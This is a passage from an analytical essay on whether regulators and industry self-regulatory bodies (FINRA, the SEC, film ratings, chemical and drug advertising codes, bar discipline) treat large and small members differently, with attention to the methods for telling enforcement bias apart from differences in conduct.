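Defenders of the system reply, almost certainly correctly, that large firms pay the largest fines. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* lists a $20 million fine against UBS Financial Services for violating anti-money-laundering rules, and a few penalties that large can determine a year's total. FINRA's statistics for 2020 to 2024 show that total fines and disgorgement were highest in 2023 ($103.2 million), the year with the fewest actions, and lowest in 2020 ($60.7 million), the year with the most actions.

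The same thing happened in 2025, when fines, restitution and disgorgement together rose 77%, from $87 million to $154 million, while the number of actions fell, according to the Eversheds Sutherland analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The average per action more than doubled, from about $158,000 to about $357,000.

FINRA's sanction guidelines also call for larger fines against larger firms. A September 2022 revision introduced different fine ranges for firms of different sizes and removed the upper limit for certain violations by mid-size and large firms, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Analysis of FINRA disciplinary actions shows decrease in sanctions and cases*. This partly answers the complaint that a fine a bank would hardly notice can ruin a small brokerage. But small firms also complain about FINRA's decisions to seek sanctions, and the guidelines apply only after those decisions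 are made.

It is less clear whether large firms also pay more relative to their size. FINRA's fines came to $75 million in 2025, by Eversheds Sutherland's count. If large and small firms had paid all of it between them, large firms could have paid 90% and still paid no more per representative than small firms. The small firms' 10% would have been $7.5 million, or about $73,000 for each of the 103 actions against them. If their average fine was higher than that, small firms paid more per representative than large ones. FINRA's yearly totals don't show whether it was.

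FINRA spends the fines it collects on its own projects, which could give it a reason to punish firms. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* mentions $27.7 million for tools and systems used in examinations, investigations and disciplinary work. If this incentive has any effect, it should work in small firms' favour, because a regulator that wanted the money would pursue a large firm like UBS before a small one like Alder Securities.

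Publicity is another part of the punishment. GRIP's *FINRA releases 2024 Industry Snapshot as enforcement decline prompts criticism*, citing Bloomberg, reports that FINRA issued only ten press releases about its 426 enforcement actions in 2023, and none about a $6.1 million settlement with LPL Financial. More than 400 other actions got no press release either, so the omission is little evidence for small firms' suspicion that large ones are treated more quietly.

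### How the SEC treated large and small brokerages

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, compared large and small brokerages more carefully, using cases brought by the SEC, the government agency that supervises FINRA. His results show how the SEC behaved, so they can't establish how FINRA or any other self-regulatory organisation treats its members.

Gadinis (2009), in *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?*, examined every SEC action against broker-dealers in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007, just before the financial crisis. He counted a firm as big if its shares were listed on a stock exchange. This measure is rough, because it counts a large private partnership as small. If the SEC favours large firms, misclassifying some of them as small should make the measured gap in punishment smaller than the true one.

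The SEC can bring a case against a firm, the people responsible, or both. Gadinis reports in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* that 40% of actions against big broker-dealers named only the company, compared with 10% for smaller firms. When the SEC pursued a big firm, its employees were therefore much more likely to escape a charge than employees of a smaller firm.

Part of this gap has innocent explanations. At a firm like Alder Securities, the owner approves the sales, so a case against the firm is nearly always a case against her too. A small firm may also have so little money that penalizing the company alone would accomplish nothing, and its owner could open another firm. At a large firm, the failure may be spread over several departments, so nobody is clearly to blame. The 40% and 10% are also unadjusted shares, whereas his other two findings account for the kind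 of violation and the harm it did.

The second finding is that the SEC was less likely to take big firms and their employees to federal court for the same type of violation and similar harm to investors. It could instead bring a case in an administrative proceeding before a judge within the agency. Court was worse for people in finance because a court that found a violation was more likely to ban the defendant from the industry.

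Gadinis then looked only at the administrative cases, which the SEC controls more directly. Here too, big firms and their employees were less likely to be banned for the same violation and similar harm. He accepts that policy goals such as protecting the financial system could justify going easy on a large firm as a whole, but he sees no such reason to treat an individual better because the employer is big.

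Gadinis's comparison depends on how well he measured harm. He used disgorgement, the improper profit that a defendant had to give up, as a stand-in for investors' losses. Defendants negotiate this amount when they settle. If big firms' lawyers were good at bringing it down, those firms' violations were worse than they appear in the data, and there was more favouritism than he found. If the SEC instead extracted more from firms that could afford it, those firms' violations were milder than they appear, and there was less favouritism than he found.

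Gadinis also considered whether big firms behaved better because they have more compliance staff and more sophisticated clients. To check, he read the cases about failure to supervise subordinates, where he thought this concern was greatest. The facts, the type of failure and the specific omissions were so similar at small and big firms that he called the violations virtually indistinguishable from an enforcement point of view. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it compares what people did. But it relies on one author's judgment about a subset of cases, so it can't rule out differences in conduct in other cases.

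Better lawyers didn't seem to explain the gap either, because it persisted in cases where both big and small firms had probably hired outside counsel. Gadinis found tentative support for the idea that SEC officials may have been favouring possible future employers, because big firms with headquarters in desirable locations received lower sanctions than big firms elsewhere. But firms in those locations could differ in other ways, and he offers the idea only as a hypothesis.

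Only some of these results could also occur at FINRA. It cannot choose between a court and an administrative judge, because all its contested cases start before its own hearing panels. But it decides whether to charge a firm alone or its employees as well, and whether to seek a bar.

### Automatic penalties and waivers

A later analysis found a similar split in the SEC's record after the financial crisis. For Roll Call's 2018 investigation, *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms*, Georgetown law professor Urska Velikonja examined all 1,620 settlements that the SEC reached from fiscal 2008 to fiscal 2017. In 762 of them, the violation was serious enough to trigger the automatic loss of either the firm's right to sell new securities without prior SEC review or its access to private capital markets.

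The SEC can waive these penalties, and did in 197 of the 762 settlements, or 26%. Most companies that received waivers were very large, including the four biggest American banks. Nearly all of the 565 settlements without a waiver involved smaller firms. JPMorgan settled seven cases that carried automatic penalties, paid $2.26 billion in fines, and got a waiver every time.

These figures are less conclusive than the headline suggests. The SEC publishes the waivers it grants but not the requests it denies, so outsiders can't tell how often small firms asked. Many probably had no reason to, because the right to sell securities without prior review is reserved for established issuers, and a small advisory firm that never had it loses nothing when the SEC withholds it. The loss might be minor even for a bank. Velikonja herself doubted that it mattered much, because a company without the privilege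 can still raise as much capital as it wants. Exclusion from private markets for up to five years is more serious, but Roll Call does not separate the two penalties by firm size.

J.W. Verret, a law professor who defended the waivers, argued that large firms receive them because they have better compliance systems, and that a whole company shouldn't suffer for the misconduct of a few employees. The first argument weakens each time the same bank needs another waiver. The second is stronger, but it implies that the SEC should punish those employees instead. Gadinis found that in the years he studied, the SEC was less likely to punish individual employees at big firms. Richard Painter, another law professor, told Roll Call that shareholders pay the fines while managers escape the consequences of their decisions.

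### Are the offences at small firms worse?

Defenders of large firms can also argue that small firms receive harsher sanctions because they commit worse fraud. Thomas Lee Hazen, who teaches securities law at the University of North Carolina, told Roll Call that smaller firms had traditionally done much worse things than the blue-chip firms, but that around 2000 it became apparent that the big firms were doing many of the same things. His impression agrees with what Gadinis found in the supervision cases, but most of those cases date from a period when the SEC had already turned its attention to Wall Street.

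FINRA's published totals don't break down charges by firm size, so they can't show whether small firms are punished more harshly. Its stated priorities suggest why small firms might face more serious cases without being singled out. FINRA prioritizes cases involving harm to customers, especially elderly ones, harm to market integrity, and repeat offenders. Misconduct at a brokerage that sells investments to retired people fits the first priority, while misconduct in a bank's merger advisory department is less likely to qualify, however much money is involved, because the department has no elderly customers. A firm's line of business can therefore affect its chance of facing a case as much as its size does, and a small firm that depends on retail sales has no other business to dilute that risk.

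A researcher could do a study like Gadinis's on FINRA, which keeps an online database of its disciplinary actions. Eckert and Paredes recommended that FINRA make the database easier to search and offer its contents to commercial legal research services. The researcher could then collect the failure-to-supervise cases, look up how many representatives each firm had, and check whether FINRA charged the supervisor along with the firm.

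## What happens under voluntary industry codes?

Voluntary codes carry lighter penalties than those FINRA or a state bar can impose, and a trade association may be reluctant to use even these on its biggest members. The evidence from three industries is mixed. Hollywood's ratings board was more lenient with the big studios, the American chemical industry punished almost nobody under its code, and some of the world's largest drug companies were repeatedly found to have broken their industry's advertising codes in Britain and Sweden.

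### Film ratings

Two trade associations, one for the big studios and one for cinema owners, set up the American film rating system. According to the Classification and Rating Administration's *Classification and Rating Rules*, the office that issues the ratings is an independent division of the studios' association. Around 2010, eight parents rated films by majority vote. The association said they had no previous ties to the film industry and that their job was to rate each film as most American parents would.

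In 2011, the association's members were Disney, Paramount, Sony, Fox, Universal and Warner. Members must submit every film they distribute. Other distributors can skip the process, but Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reports that virtually all feature films meant for American cinemas go through it. In practice, independent distributors depend on a body that belongs to their largest competitors.

A harsh film rating can be expensive, although it isn't a punishment, since making a violent film breaks no rule. An R rating restricts children's access, and children buy about a third of tickets. In one large sample, films rated PG or PG-13 (the milder categories) earned 76% more at the box office than films rated R. Some of that gap would probably exist without ratings, because family films appeal to more people.

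Business-school professors David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson used this sample in *The Ratings Game* (2011) to test whether films with the same content received the same rating. They measured content using Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes films in detail for parents and gives them numerical scores. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* puts the sample at 2,404 films. At a given level of content, ratings were more lenient for films from the association's members than for films from independents, and more lenient for films whose producers and directors were better connected in the industry. Directors who had made R-rated films before received stricter ratings than their new films' content would predict.

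Published summaries differ on the size of the studios' advantage. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that big-studio films on the borderline between PG-13 and R were 26% less likely to get an R. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson says that a moderately explicit film might be twice as likely to get an R if an independent distributed it. Both can be right if they describe different films. Suppose a borderline film has a 50% chance of an R with an independent and 37% with a studio, which is 26% less. A milder film might have a 10% chance with an independent and 5% with a studio. The independent's risk would then be double the studio's, but the gap would be 5 percentage points instead of 13.

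If the rating caused the whole 76% difference in earnings, the advantage would add about 7% to the borderline film's expected box-office takings. That is an upper estimate, but a distributor with a few films a year would notice a gain of that size.

Unlike the figures on lawyers and brokers, the study doesn't leave out undetected cases, because the board rates every film that a distributor submits and doesn't rely on complaints or inspections. The researchers could also look up each film's content. If similar films receive different ratings, either the board treated them differently or their content differed in ways the scores miss.

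The scores surely miss some differences between films, such as tone, and parents might reasonably want a stricter rating for the bleaker of two films with the same score. If independents make more bleak films, some of the apparent favouritism is a difference in content. Sorenson's example is *Lost in Translation*, an independent film rated R, and *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy rated PG-13. He considers them equally risqué, but other viewers could disagree. The scores could also hide part of the favouritism. If the official ratings influenced the website's reviewers, the reviewers would have scored harshly rated independent films too high.

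Studios may also know better than independent film-makers what the ratings board will accept. Capital Research Center, an advocacy group that calls the system a sign of a cartel, describes a film-maker who got no guidance on how to earn a milder rating for his independent film. When his *South Park* film for Paramount received an NC-17, the most restrictive rating, the board told the film's makers exactly what to change to get an R. This is one anecdote from a hostile source, but it suggests how a large company could get a milder rating even if the board's final vote is no more lenient towards it.

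The researchers suggest three explanations. The raters may respond to a studio's power, think better of a film because of its makers' reputation, or expect film-makers to keep producing the kind of film they are known for. The last explanation fits the stricter treatment of directors who had already made R-rated films. The study does not establish which explanation is correct, but its separate result for well-connected producers and directors suggests that having few connections is a disadvantage regardless of who distributes the film.

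An independent film-maker who suspected favouritism could do little about it on appeal. Capital Research Center describes an appeals board that drew its members from the same industry interests, plus some clergy, and did not let film-makers cite similar films that had received a different rating. Under that rule, a film-maker could not make the kind of comparison that Waguespack and Sorenson's study relies on.

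### A chemical industry code that expelled nobody

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, adopted a code called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations impose such codes only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control or are inherently unsafe.

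All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

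King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway, through embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new values, or the exchange of good practice. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical in inverse proportion to the smallest spill a company had to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

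They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size, branch and year*

A positive result means a facility was dirtier than comparable facilities, so a company doesn't score worse for being large or for making products that are dirty to manufacture.

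The companies in the programme were bigger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than the rest of the industry. They were also dirtier than comparable companies. King and Lenox's estimates imply that an otherwise average company with about 140 employees had a 3% chance of belonging to the programme in 1990. That chance would rise to about 10% with ten times as many employees, or to about 5% with emissions one standard deviation worse.

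Between 1990 and 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record. That comparison is weak, however, because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

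Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' average annual improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. The difference remained when the researchers compared companies with their own records. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, small companies, most of which had not joined, faced more pressure because large companies had signed an unenforced code.

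A code of this sort protects a poor performer by making it look like the other members. Without the code, a careless company would need an environmental policy of its own, which a journalist could compare with DuPont's. Once both have joined, they can point to the same ten principles. After an accident, the careless company can argue that it followed accepted practice. This protection lasts as long as outsiders cannot easily measure the company's conduct and the association will not expel it.

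If it joined, a plant with 60 employees could use this protection just as well as a multinational could. A careless company also doesn't bear all the harm it does to the industry's name. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry rather than on individual companies.

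These results have limits. The companies reported their own emissions, and members may have reported more fully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier. The data also leave out workplace accidents and emergency planning, which the code covered. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

An industry representative later told Duke University's student newspaper that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. The findings therefore describe Responsible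 Care in the 1990s and may not apply to the later version.

### Drug advertising in Britain and Sweden

The British drug industry has had an advertising code since 1958, and the Swedish industry since 1969. In each country the main trade association appoints a body to enforce the code, and the government's drug regulator leaves much of the policing to it. A panel of officials decides complaints in Britain, and in Sweden a physician decides most of them. Industry representatives hold about half the seats on the committees that hear appeals. The Swedish code also applies to members of separate associations for small life-science companies and for makers of generic drugs.

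*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) covers every complaint and ruling from 2004 to 2012. The British body found a breach in 597 cases and the Swedish one in 536, more than one a week in each country. The sources of the complaints differed greatly between the two countries.

| Source of the complaint | Britain | Sweden |
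|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Other individuals, including employees and anonymous complainants | 192 (21%) | 34 (4%) |
| Government drug regulator | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
| The body's own monitoring of advertisements | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Other organisations, and other cases opened by the British body's director | 119 (13%) | 30 (3%) |

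Sweden's body could monitor advertising because companies had to send it copies of their advertisements. The British body was also supposed to monitor routinely, but companies sent it material only on request. It opened two cases through monitoring in nine years. From 2006 to 2012 it resolved questions about another 25 advertisements directly with the companies. If a British company accepts such a finding and withdraws the material, it pays no charge and the body publishes no case report.

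Seven large companies accounted for 94 of the 211 rulings that the two bodies treated as particularly serious: Pfizer, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly. All seven ranked among the world's 17 largest drug companies by sales in 2012. The remaining 117 rulings were against 39 other companies, an average of three each.

These counts don't show that the bodies were harder on large companies, because a company with many products runs more advertisements and has more chances to break the code. Zetterqvist and her colleagues don't report individual companies' breaches per advertisement or per euro of sales. They also assigned an acquired company's breaches to its buyer, which raises the largest companies' totals somewhat. Pfizer's 19 serious rulings, for example, include any against Wyeth before Pfizer owned it.

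Large companies may appear so often partly because their rivals can afford to complain about them. A drug company must first try to settle its dispute directly with the other company. If it then complains and loses, it pays an administrative charge, which members of the public never pay. A large company with a competing product has the lawyers and the motive to take this risk, while a small company may have neither.

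But rivals probably account for only part of the pattern. In Britain, health professionals and other individuals brought about 39% of the complaints that led to serious rulings, and cases in the director's name made up another 40%. Companies and all other organisations brought the remaining fifth or so, although some of the director's cases may have begun with a rival's allegation that a company had broken an earlier promise. In Sweden, monitoring alone produced 44% of the serious cases. A proper test would need complaints broken down by the size of both the complainant and the accused, which Zetterqvist and colleagues do not provide.

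The penalties were small. Charges in Britain averaged about €701,000 a year for the whole industry, or roughly €10,600 for each case in breach. Neither country set its charges according to a company's size. A charge of €10,600 would be about 0.5% of sales for a company that sells €2 million of medicines a year, and about 0.0005% for one that sells €2 billion. A large company could therefore lose far more cases than a small one and still pay a smaller share of its sales.

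Some companies seemed to disregard the rulings. Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly despite three successive Swedish rulings against such claims. The British body could also order audits and public reprimands, and the trade association temporarily suspended members three times. Sweden's bodies never used their power to demand a corrective statement.

According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the European industry association replied that charges are only one of several sanctions and that it requires national associations to publish final decisions. The journal adds that Sweden had published no rulings. This seems to be a mistake, since Zetterqvist and colleagues found the Swedish case reports on the trade association's public website. But a report on a website is milder publicity than the advertisements in the professional press that announce serious British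 breaches.

### Why large companies fared differently

| | Film ratings | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Drug advertising codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Studios' and cinema owners' associations | Chemical manufacturers' association | National drug industry associations |
| Who applied them | A board of parents employed by the studios' association | Each company assessed itself | Bodies appointed by the associations |
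| What a company could lose | Ticket sales, through a stricter rating | Membership, though nobody was expelled | Small charges and reputation; in Britain, also membership for a time |
| What researchers measured | Ratings of films with similar content | Emissions of members and non-members | Complaints and rulings |
| How large companies fared | More lenient ratings | No penalties, like all other members | Many findings of breach, with trivial charges |

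Only the film study measures bias, because it compares how the body treated large and small companies while holding their conduct roughly constant. The chemical study compares members with outsiders and had no penalties to analyse. The drug study counts rulings without adjusting for how much each company advertised, so a large drug company could still have been treated somewhat leniently in each case.

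Trade associations set up the rules and the enforcement systems in all three industries, so industry control can't explain why large companies fared differently from one industry to another. Having outsiders make the decisions doesn't explain it either. In 2000, King and Lenox cited the film ratings board as an example of a wholly independent body that could apply an association's standards. Waguespack and Sorenson later found that the board favoured the association's members, even though the people on it were supposed to be ordinary parents.

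How often people bring cases probably matters more. Drug advertising reaches doctors and competitors who know the subject and have reasons to object, and Sweden's body also received copies of the advertisements. Someone could therefore challenge a large company without waiting for the industry association to act. Chemical companies, by contrast, reported on themselves, and few neighbours of a plant could tell whether it was following the code.

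The rules also differed in how much room they left for judgment. A drug company's claim about a medicine can be checked against the product's official description and the published trials. No similar document settles whether a scene is suitable for a 12-year-old, so a studio's reputation has more chance to affect the answer.

Another possible explanation is that large drug companies tolerated frequent findings against them because the findings cost them so little. If the British charge had been 1% of sales, they might have fought every case, demanded changes to the code or threatened to leave. A rating can affect a film's earnings far more, so studios have a stronger reason to seek lenient treatment. Three industries are too few to separate this explanation from the others.

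The example of the American nuclear industry suggests that a self-regulator can act against a member even when the stakes are high. King and Lenox describe how the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute did not have to impose that penalty itself, and the plant's owner could not avoid it by resigning.

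## Do small members break the rules more often, or are they only caught more often?

Researchers can check what is in a film, but nobody can list the violations by lawyers or brokers that a regulator never noticed. A violation leads to discipline only if the regulator detects it and then brings a charge, so three quantities determine what share of a group faces discipline in a year:

*discipline rate = violation rate × chance of detection × chance of a charge once detected*

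(This assumes, for simplicity, that every charge succeeds and that no innocent member faces one.)

In a hypothetical biased profession, small and large members break the rules equally often, but the regulator notices a larger share of small members' violations and charges a larger share of those it notices. In a hypothetical even-handed profession, the regulator treats everyone alike, but small members break the rules four times as often as large ones.

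| | Violation rate | Chance of detection | Chance of a charge once detected | Discipline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased profession, small members | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Biased profession, large members | 5% | 20% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Even-handed profession, small members | 8% | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| Even-handed profession, large members | 2% | 25% | 50% | 0.25% |

Both regulators would publish the same figures, with small members disciplined four times as often as large ones. We therefore can't tell from discipline counts alone which profession we are looking at, although the two need different remedies. If each group has 10,000 members, 475 large members in the biased profession break the rules each year without being disciplined, and their clients need a tougher regulator. In the even-handed profession, only 175 large members go undisciplined after breaking the rules, along with 700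 small members.

Access to the regulator's files would help only partly. The biased regulator's files would show an outsider that it charged half of the small members it caught and a quarter of the large ones. But if a regulator charged half of those it caught in each group, and caught 40% of small violators and 10% of large ones, the discipline rates would again be 1% and 0.25%, and its files would show no bias.

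### Why small practices might break more rules

Ruth Alder approved an unsuitable sale without reading the file, and because she was also her firm's compliance officer, nobody else was going to read it. Lawyers who work alone also have nobody to check their work. Dorsainvil, writing in the D.C. Bar's magazine, Washington Lawyer (2019), says that lawyers in small firms have few chances to discuss a case with a colleague, and that some dabble in areas of law they know little about. My Law License's *Does Bar Pick on Solo Practitioners* (2008), an opinion post without data, adds that solo practitioners tend to be less organised, miss deadlines and take on too much work. A lawyer who is short of money also has a reason to accept a case that she should turn down.

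Small practices may also get into trouble because their lawyers handle clients' money themselves. The best figures on this come from Victoria, Australia, though they describe government enforcement, because the regulator there is a statutory body accountable to the state's parliament. In *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*, Sklar, Taouk and colleagues linked 15,887 complaints from 2005 to 2015 to a register of 20,090 lawyers. Only 17% of the lawyers were authorized to operate a trust account at the start of the period, but nearly half of the complaints involved lawyers with that authority. Their odds of a complaint were 2.9 times those of other lawyers of the same age group, sex, location, and type and size of practice.

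Trust accounts don't explain the whole difference by size. After adjustment for them, the odds of a complaint were still 3.4 times as high for lawyers in firms of up to 10 as for those in firms of more than 100. Differences in supervision or in the kind of client could account for some of the rest.

Financial strain is harder to classify, because it can affect detection as well as conduct. Christopher Robertson gives an example in the report accompanying MacLeod's memo to the California bar's trustees. Two equally careless lawyers each forget to record a $200 cheque drawn on their client trust account, then write another for $400. One started with $5,000 in the account, so the second cheque clears and nobody learns of the mistake. The other started with $500, so the second cheque overdraws her account by $100 and the bank must report her to the bar.

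### Why violations at large firms might stay hidden

Large firms can deal with a problem before any regulator hears of it. Dorsainvil says that ethics counsel and supervisors at these firms can spot a lawyer in difficulty and step in before a client is harmed, and that "we do not receive complaints about these lawyers". Some of these interventions prevent violations. Others probably follow a violation and keep it private, such as when a partner corrects an associate's false time records and refunds the client. Neither kind leads to a complaint, but the first lowers a large firm's true violation rate, while the second lowers only its chance of detection.

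When a regulator writes to a large firm, the firm's lawyers can turn to an internal general counsel. Solo practitioners and lawyers in smaller firms often lack such help and seek counsel later in the process, according to a disciplinary defense lawyer writing for ALI CLE, a provider of legal training. This difference could make lawyers at large firms less likely to be charged, even after a regulator detects a violation.

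My Law License argues that corporate clients have little use for the disciplinary process because it won't win them a money judgment. If the mistake is serious, they sue. They also tend to know their lawyer by the name of the firm. This can protect individual lawyers, since a client who has dealt with six people on a matter may not know which of them missed a deadline.

When a client doesn't complain about a lawyer, few other people would. In Victoria, clients and other members of the public made 91% of the complaints, fellow lawyers made 7%, and the regulator itself started 2%. If large-firm clients there preferred to settle in private, the regulator would have no record of most of what went wrong at those firms.

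### The trouble with controlling for complaints

Researchers often try to separate conduct from bias by comparing members who have the same number of complaints or the same access to counsel. This doesn't work if bias affects who draws complaints or who can pay for counsel.

In the biased profession, researchers who compared only members whose violations had been detected would find that the regulator charged small members twice as often as large ones. They would miss the other factor of two, which came from detection. If they compared only members who had been charged, they would find no gap, even though the whole fourfold gap was due to bias.

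Above the Law's *Study Finds That Bar Discipline Is Totally Racist Shocking Absolutely No One* (2019) describes Farkas's study of race and bar discipline in California. Adjusting for the number of complaints alone would lower Black men's rates to 1.4% for probation and 1.6% for disbarment or resignation. Complaints thus account for nearly four-fifths of each gap between Black and white men, and Farkas's other controls account for the rest.

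Schachtman Law's *Does the California State Bar Discriminate Unlawfully?* cites the Bar's statement that the added variables "explained all of the differences in probation and disbarment rates" as proof that race was not the cause. Robertson thinks this inference is wrong. No model includes the most important variable, how often each group actually broke the rules, and race may have influenced the variables the models do include.

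Robertson has the stronger argument. Most complaints come from clients and banks, so a researcher who adjusts for complaints assumes that people complain equally readily about every kind of lawyer. The Bar's staff decide whether to open an investigation, so a researcher who adjusts for investigations assumes that the staff decide fairly, which is part of what the Bar wanted to find out. Previous discipline, the strongest predictor in the study, resulted from earlier complaints and investigations in the same system.

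A complaint is both evidence about a lawyer's conduct and a step in selecting whom the Bar disciplines, and regression can't separate the two. Leaving complaints out of the controls would not solve this problem. If solo practitioners draw more complaints because they miss more deadlines, researchers who ignored complaints would mistake the effect of that misconduct for bias by the Bar.

The adjusted results do answer the narrower question of whether the Bar went on to treat members with similar records alike. It did not quite do so, because solo practitioners were still more likely to end up on probation. Even this comparison could mislead if similar records reflect different conduct. Suppose that clients of solo practitioners complain about minor problems and clients of large firms complain only about serious ones. A solo practitioner with three complaints would then have behaved better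 than a large-firm lawyer with three, and giving them the same penalty would be harsh on the solo practitioner.

Robertson notes that in the California data, once all the controls were in place, Black lawyers appeared slightly less likely to be disbarred than white lawyers with the same record. We would expect this if some of the investigations in Black lawyers' records had little substance, though it could also be chance.

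The Bar began sending lawyers notices urging them to get counsel, but Davis Vanguard reports that representation, which had been rising, leveled off after the notices began. If it had jumped instead, researchers could have checked whether discipline fell.

### Dismissal rates

A regulator that needs less evidence to charge small members than large ones should lose a larger share of its cases against small members. Researchers can therefore test for this by comparing how often cases against each group fail, without knowing how often either group breaks the rules.

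The Victorian figures allow something close to this comparison. Compared with lawyers in large firms, lawyers in small firms had 3.4 times the odds of a complaint and 13.4 times the odds of a complaint that ended in a misconduct finding. Dividing 13.4 by 3.4 suggests that a complaint was about four times as likely to lead to a finding if it was against a small-firm lawyer. The estimate is rough because misconduct findings were uncommon and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.4 runs from 7.7 to 23.2.

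The result counts against the theory that clients of small firms simply complain more readily. If they did, more of their complaints should have been trivial and fewer should have ended in a finding. The result is weaker evidence about the regulator, because the regulator's own choices affect which complaints lead to findings. Victoria's officials might have investigated small firms more thoroughly, or large firms might have defended themselves better. A test of the regulator would count how many of the cases it chose to charge failed before an independent tribunal. Dismissed complaints are also not always groundless. Sklar and colleagues point out that misconduct can be hard to prove, since lawyers may disagree about whether something was an error or a clever tactic.

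Average dismissal rates can also suggest bias where there is none. Suppose that staff bring any case with at least a 50% chance of success. Against small firms, they bring 80 cases about money missing from client accounts, which have a 90% chance of success because of bank records, and 20 borderline cases with a 50% chance. They should win 82 of the 100. Against large firms, they bring 20 of the strong cases and 80 of the borderline ones, and should win 58. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the staff were harder on large firms, although they applied the same standard to everyone.

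Now suppose that the staff lower their standard for small firms, so that the 20 borderline cases have only a 40% chance of success. They should still win 80 of the 100 cases, far more than the 58 against large firms. The win rates would still suggest that staff require stronger evidence against small firms, when they actually require less. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Only the weakest cases that staff are willing to bring reveal their standard, while the average depends mostly on the strong ones.

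Settlements make the method even less useful for a body like FINRA, because a small firm that can't afford to contest a weak case may settle it, and the settlement then counts as a success for the staff.

### Random inspections

Random audits find violations without waiting for a complaint. New Jersey's courts audit lawyers' trust accounts this way, so this is government enforcement. According to New Jersey Courts' *Random Audit Program*, a computer picks the firms, and each has an equal chance whatever its size. The auditor interviews the lawyer, reviews the books and checks that no client money is missing. A lawyer with small deficiencies gets a letter and has 45 days to respond, while missing money leads straight to a disciplinary case.

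New Jersey Courts carried out 753 audits in 2022, 769 in 2023 and 744 in 2024. The programme led to discipline for 11, 12 and 16 lawyers respectively, or about one lawyer for every 58 audits overall. Over the same three years, banks sent 459 overdraft reports, which led to discipline for 29 lawyers, or about one for every 16 reports. These ratios are approximate because a case may end in a later year than the audit or report that began it.

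An overdraft is therefore a much better clue than a random draw. But the audits caught more lawyers in total, presumably including some whose balances were large enough to hide the problem from the bank, like the luckier lawyer in Robertson's example. Robertson mentions New Jersey's programme as a way to scrutinise such lawyers more closely in California, although he warns that it would be expensive.

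These totals don't separate small firms from large ones. The courts could divide them by size, but the audits would include few large firms. If one firm in a hundred had more than 100 lawyers, three years of audits would cover about 23 such firms, and at the average rate we would expect fewer than one disciplined lawyer among them. The courts would have to audit a much higher proportion of large firms than of small ones to get a usable estimate.

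Trust-account audits also check only for the type of violation small practices may be most prone to. An auditor who reconciles a ledger won't notice that a large firm is acting for two companies with opposing interests. Even a programme that chose firms at random could make small firms look worse overall if it inspected only their weakest area.

### Matched cases

Another approach is to compare what happened to small and large members who did the same thing. Gadinis did this for government enforcement. He read the SEC's failure-to-supervise cases and found that the conduct was nearly identical at big and small brokerages. Waguespack and Sorenson did it for a self-regulator in their study of film ratings.

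Gadinis had only cases that the SEC had decided to bring, which can bias any comparison that matches charged cases. If officials charge small firms for ordinary lapses but large firms only for serious ones, the large firms' cases will tend to be worse than they appear in the written record. Equal penalties in such a sample would indicate leniency towards large firms.

A regulator could create perfect matches by experiment. Robertson cites a study in which employers who received CVs with distinctively Black names were less likely to offer an interview. A bar could similarly invent a complaint, give half of its intake staff a version about a solo practitioner and the other half a version about a partner in a large firm, and count how many in each half sent it to an investigator. Any difference beyond chance would come from how the staff treated the two lawyers. The experiment would not show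 anything about detection, because it starts with a complaint that has already been made.

### Changing who screens, or what they see

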